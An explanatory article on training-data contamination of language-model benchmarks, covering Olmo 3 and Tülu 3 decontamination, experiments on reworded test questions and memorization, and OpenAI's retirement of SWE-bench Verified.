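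To measure the effect of the leaks, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on 100 billion tokens twice, with and without decontamination. Scores on DROP and some other benchmarks were substantially lower with decontamination. This does not prove that the model had memorized test answers, because the team had also removed overlaps with the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 examples for DROP alone. The team found that all of GSM8K had leaked, yet the model scored higher on it with the clean data. They attribute this to the leaked copies being in a different format from the test, an explanation they took from the developers of another open model. An overlap between training data and a benchmark is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but developers cannot infer from it how much the score is inflated.

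### Reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data

Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data, so outsiders could check what the filters had missed. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training texts with the same content as a test question but in different words. They searched all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct and a 1% sample of the earlier training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

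The researchers computed embeddings for the training texts and for questions from two programming benchmarks: MBPP, which has simple Python tasks, and CodeForces, which has competition problems. For each question, they took training texts from the most similar 0.1% and had a Gemini model check up to 100 from each dataset for duplicates of the question. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the apparent duplicates, and the researchers labeled 190 examples themselves to test the judgments.

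Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The CodeForces figure falls to 28.4% if only the closest match counts. The researchers consider these numbers underestimates because they examined so little of the pretraining data.

"Contamination" may be too strong a word for some of this overlap. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having seen the benchmark. The matching text that Spiesberger and colleagues show is a different solution to the same task. An 8-gram search would probably miss it, and a search limited to prompts would miss any such solution that appeared only in an answer.

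The results also support the Tülu 3 team's objection to embeddings. Even within the most similar 0.1% of training texts for MBPP, only 40% were real duplicates, so deleting that whole group would have removed more harmless texts than duplicates.

The search also found exact copies of test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's scores. The first version of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, released in February 2026, reported that at least 49.5% of the puzzles were in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, and the revised version gives 70%. An 8-gram search ought to find exact copies, so the problem lay in how Ai2 applied the filter. The rule about generic phrases may have let the puzzles through because they share a lot of standard wording, but that is a guess.

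Olmo 3 Instruct's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 during reinforcement learning, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute to the copies. They did not test this by training a version without the copies. The score had already risen by 10.4 points during DPO, where they found no duplicates, so the model was also improving by other means.

### Whether reworded questions raise scores

To measure the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. Some runs used exact copies and others used reworded ones. The third benchmark, MuSR, tests reasoning about long stories generated from logical outlines. The researchers focused on its 250 murder mysteries, which they could reword by generating a new story from the same outline. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one type of rewording for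 each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: trained half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had not trained on, so it must have learned how to handle this kind of puzzle. But it did not improve on True Detective, a separate benchmark of mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow" generalization, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the half of the questions the model had trained on, while reworded copies helped with both halves and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3 to 67.0. Rewording did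 little for ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered the score to 28.0.

The training answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from imitating its reasoning, which a stray duplicate on the web would not provide.

In a second experiment, with a smaller dose of contamination, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples with reworded MuSR questions, four for each mystery in one half of the set. The base version of Olmo 3 7B, trained on this mixture, scored 16.9 points higher on that half than the same model trained on clean data, and 11.4 points higher on the other half. Two Qwen models gained 13.2 and 15.3 points on the trained half, and 9.9 and 11.4 on the other. In the February version, the researchers had called the evidence for gains on the other half mixed, and the revised results are stronger evidence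 for them.

The researchers describe this dose as realistic because about four in every 10,000 training texts duplicated a given MBPP problem. But MBPP's tasks are unusually common in ordinary code, and the same search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows the effect on a benchmark whose questions people often write independently, and the effect could be much smaller for less common kinds of question.

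Tülu 3's development scores could include gains of this kind, since the 8-gram search would have missed their source. The team also could not search Llama 3.1's pretraining data, which Meta has not released, although any test questions in that data would affect Meta's own assistant too. The unseen suite offers some protection. The MuSR gains did not carry over to True Detective, and a gain from reworded MATH problems should similarly show up less on DeepMind Mathematics. But this protection works only if the training data contains few reworded questions from the unseen benchmarks, and the team checked for those only with the same 8-gram search.

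## Which public datasets contained test questions

The 8-gram search found heavy overlap in nine public datasets. For each, Lambert and colleagues list the benchmarks that had more than 5% of their questions in that dataset. The team cleaned five of the datasets, released the cleaned versions and trained on them, and left out the other four.

| Dataset | Share of each benchmark's questions that matched | Share of the dataset deleted |
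|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval 70.7% | 3.5% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% | 11.3% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH 30.7% | Left out |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval 19.2%, TruthfulQA 19.1% | Left out |
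| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval 18.3% | Left out |
| LMSys Chat 1M | Do-Anything-Now 90.3%, JailbreakTrigger 75.0%, AlpacaEval 46.5%, AGIEval English 18.7%, HumanEval 17.7%, BigBench-Hard 10.6%, MMLU 10.3%, HarmBench 9.4%, TruthfulQA 9.2%, GSM8K 8.9% | Left out |

Do-Anything-Now, JailbreakTrigger, WildGuardTest and HarmBench are four of the six tests in the safety average. AGIEval English is the table's only benchmark from the unseen suite.

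The overlap percentage is the share of a benchmark's problems that matched something in a training dataset, and a high overlap is a reason to distrust scores on that benchmark. The removal percentage is the share of the dataset deleted because of those matches. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, 116 (70.7%) matched something in Evol CodeAlpaca, a collection of about 111,000 coding exercises. Deleting every matching exercise removed about 3,900 of them, or 3.5% of the collection. NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, matched a much smaller share of its benchmark but lost a larger share of its own contents. About 8,200 of its problems matched 910 of the 5,000 in MATH.

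The leaked questions often appeared many times in the same dataset. Evol CodeAlpaca had roughly 34 matching exercises for each leaked HumanEval problem, and NuminaMath-TIR had about nine for each leaked MATH problem. These are averages, and a single exercise can match several test questions.

The list of contaminated datasets is incomplete. The team's own rule counts a dataset as contaminated when the overlap exceeds 2%, but the list omits overlaps between 2% and 5%. The paper also describes the list inconsistently, in one place as the full list of significantly contaminated datasets and in another as a list of some of them. A dataset's absence is therefore weak evidence that it was clean.

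### What went into Tülu 3

The five cleaned datasets supplied about 372,000 of the 939,344 prompts used for SFT, or 40%. Removing them entirely would have hurt the model's performance. When the team retrained the 8B model without WildChat, for example, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5.

The team sometimes had reasons besides contamination for excluding a dataset. It rejected ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations that users had posted online, because those users had never agreed to its release or its use in training. The team's rule for unseen benchmarks required excluding LMSys Chat 1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, because it overlapped with AGIEval English.

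The paper is inconsistent about three other datasets:

- **Daring-Anteater.** One passage says that the team included a subset of this Nvidia dataset to teach precise instruction following. The contamination list says that the team left it out, and it does not appear in the table of datasets used for training. The passage probably describes an earlier mixture.
- **OpenAssistant.** The training data includes 7,132 prompts from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, although OpenAssistant 2 is among the excluded datasets. These are different releases. The one in the training data is the release that Ai2 had already used for the first Tülu. The paper gives no overlap figure for it, so readers cannot tell whether it shares the later release's overlap with AlpacaEval.
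- **UltraFeedback.** The table of training data marks this dataset as modified because of contamination, and the text calls it a decontaminated subset, but the paper doesn't say which benchmarks it matched or how much the team deleted. The team also removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from ShareGPT, for legal reasons. Given ShareGPT's overlaps, that probably removed some test questions too.

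Because of these discrepancies, the released datasets are a more reliable guide than the paper's text to exactly what went into the models. None of the discrepancies suggests that the team knowingly trained on contaminated data.

### Chat logs and jailbreak prompts

Lambert and colleagues conclude from the list that logs of real chatbot use are likely to contain benchmark questions and need decontamination before training. The best evidence is LMSys Chat 1M, which overlaps with ten benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety. Its size probably contributes, since a million conversations offer many chances of a match.

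WildChat is weaker evidence for this lesson. Its GPT-4 conversations have more than 5% overlap with only two tests, both made of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. The largest overlaps with MATH and HumanEval are in collections of problems and instructions, so developers who screened only their chat logs would have missed them.

The jailbreak figures may also not be comparable to the rest, because a match can come from the template alone. Each of the 300 prompts in the Do-Anything-Now test inserts a harmful request from HarmBench into a template, typically a long passage telling the model to play a character without rules. If the template has 400 tokens and the request has 15, a user's prompt with the same template and a completely different request would match 400 of the 415 tokens, or 96%. The search would report a leaked test question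 even though the request had never appeared in the training data.

The paper's figures are consistent with this possibility, though it does not examine it. In LMSys Chat 1M, 90.3% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts match, but only 9.4% of HarmBench's requests do. In WildChat, the figures are 54.0% and at most 5%. If complete test prompts had leaked, the requests inside them should usually have matched too. The evidence is not conclusive, because Do-Anything-Now may draw on only a small selection of HarmBench's requests.

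The amount of data deleted from WildChat also suggests that the matches came from popular jailbreak templates, which circulated widely and which many people tried. The team removed roughly 13,000 conversations, or dozens for each matching test prompt, and it is unlikely that so many users pasted in questions from an obscure safety test.

Deleting these conversations was still reasonable. Do-Anything-Now tests whether a model can resist jailbreak prompts, and training on the same prompts gives a model an advantage if the training answers were refusals, but could lower its score if they complied. An overlap with a jailbreak test is therefore less informative than an overlap with MATH, where leaked material would normally raise the score.

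### What removing the questions changed

Lambert and colleagues report little evidence of how much the leaked questions raised scores. Their only measurements are the small drops after the decontamination rounds, and they do not give scores before and after cleaning for any single dataset.

The missing comparison, between a model trained on the original dataset and one trained on the cleaned version, would matter most for Evol CodeAlpaca. It would show how much the matches to 116 HumanEval problems had added to the score. The development average includes both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more thorough checks, so any effect would have counted twice. A third run, with 3,900 exercises deleted at random, would separate the effect of the leak from the effect of having less data.

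In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including its solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

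The gain came entirely from memorization. The researchers tested the models on two altered versions of MATH, one that reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and another that changed only the numbers. Scores on both fell to almost zero, regardless of how many copies of the original the model had been trained on.

A leak can affect a model without visibly changing its score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model assigns those solutions a higher probability. They used the uncontaminated models to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of training on clean text could reach. Training on a single copy of the test set took almost all of the models below that limit but did not visibly improve their accuracy.

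Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect in some conditions. The leaked questions became a smaller share of the total, and the loss of heavily contaminated models rose. Extra training raised the loss of models with 34 million parameters only above about 32 copies of the leaked questions, but one copy was enough for models with 93 million. This suggests that larger models lose the advantage more readily.

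Finetuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test questions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them, made no difference at ten, and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, finetuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models were therefore learning some mathematics while forgetting memorized solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test loss.

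The threshold of 10 to 100 copies does not apply directly to Tülu 3. If the team had trained on the original Evol CodeAlpaca, the model would have seen about 68 matching exercises for each leaked HumanEval problem over two passes through the SFT data, but many would have been variations rather than exact copies. Tülu 3 8B is also more than 20 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. It would also have seen the leaked problems late in training, with little new data afterwards to dilute their effect.

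Small models that can barely solve a MATH problem can also only memorize the text of a leaked question, while a more capable model can learn a method from it. This happened when Spiesberger and colleagues added a few reworded murder mysteries to finetuning data. Their experiment is closer to Tülu 3's situation because they finetuned a model of similar size, and it suggests that even a few copies can matter, at least on some benchmarks.

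### Models with closed training data

Ai2 could remove test questions only from its own training data. Lambert and colleagues noted that on November 20, 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data, so outsiders could not search that data for test questions. If those models had trained on test questions, removing such questions only from Tülu 3's data may have put it at a disadvantage, although the size of any such effect is unknown. In 2024, researchers were already calling on developers to report how much their training data overlapped with the tests they used.

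Outsiders can still look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one possible sign by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Going from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a memorized solution. They did not test whether this would work on much larger models.

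A more direct approach is to ask a model for the test material. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it released in 2024. Each task describes a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the tasks.

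One reason was contamination. For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to reproduce what they had memorized. GPT-5 was given the correct fix, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

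The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The flawed tasks made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

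The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

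OpenAI's results show contamination, but it did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized or estimate how many points this added. Other evaluators also doubt the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same procedure found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But a model may have trained on a task even if it fails to recall it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, including a single copy of the test set in training clearly changed the probabilities the models assigned, but their answers looked no different from those of models that had not trained on it.
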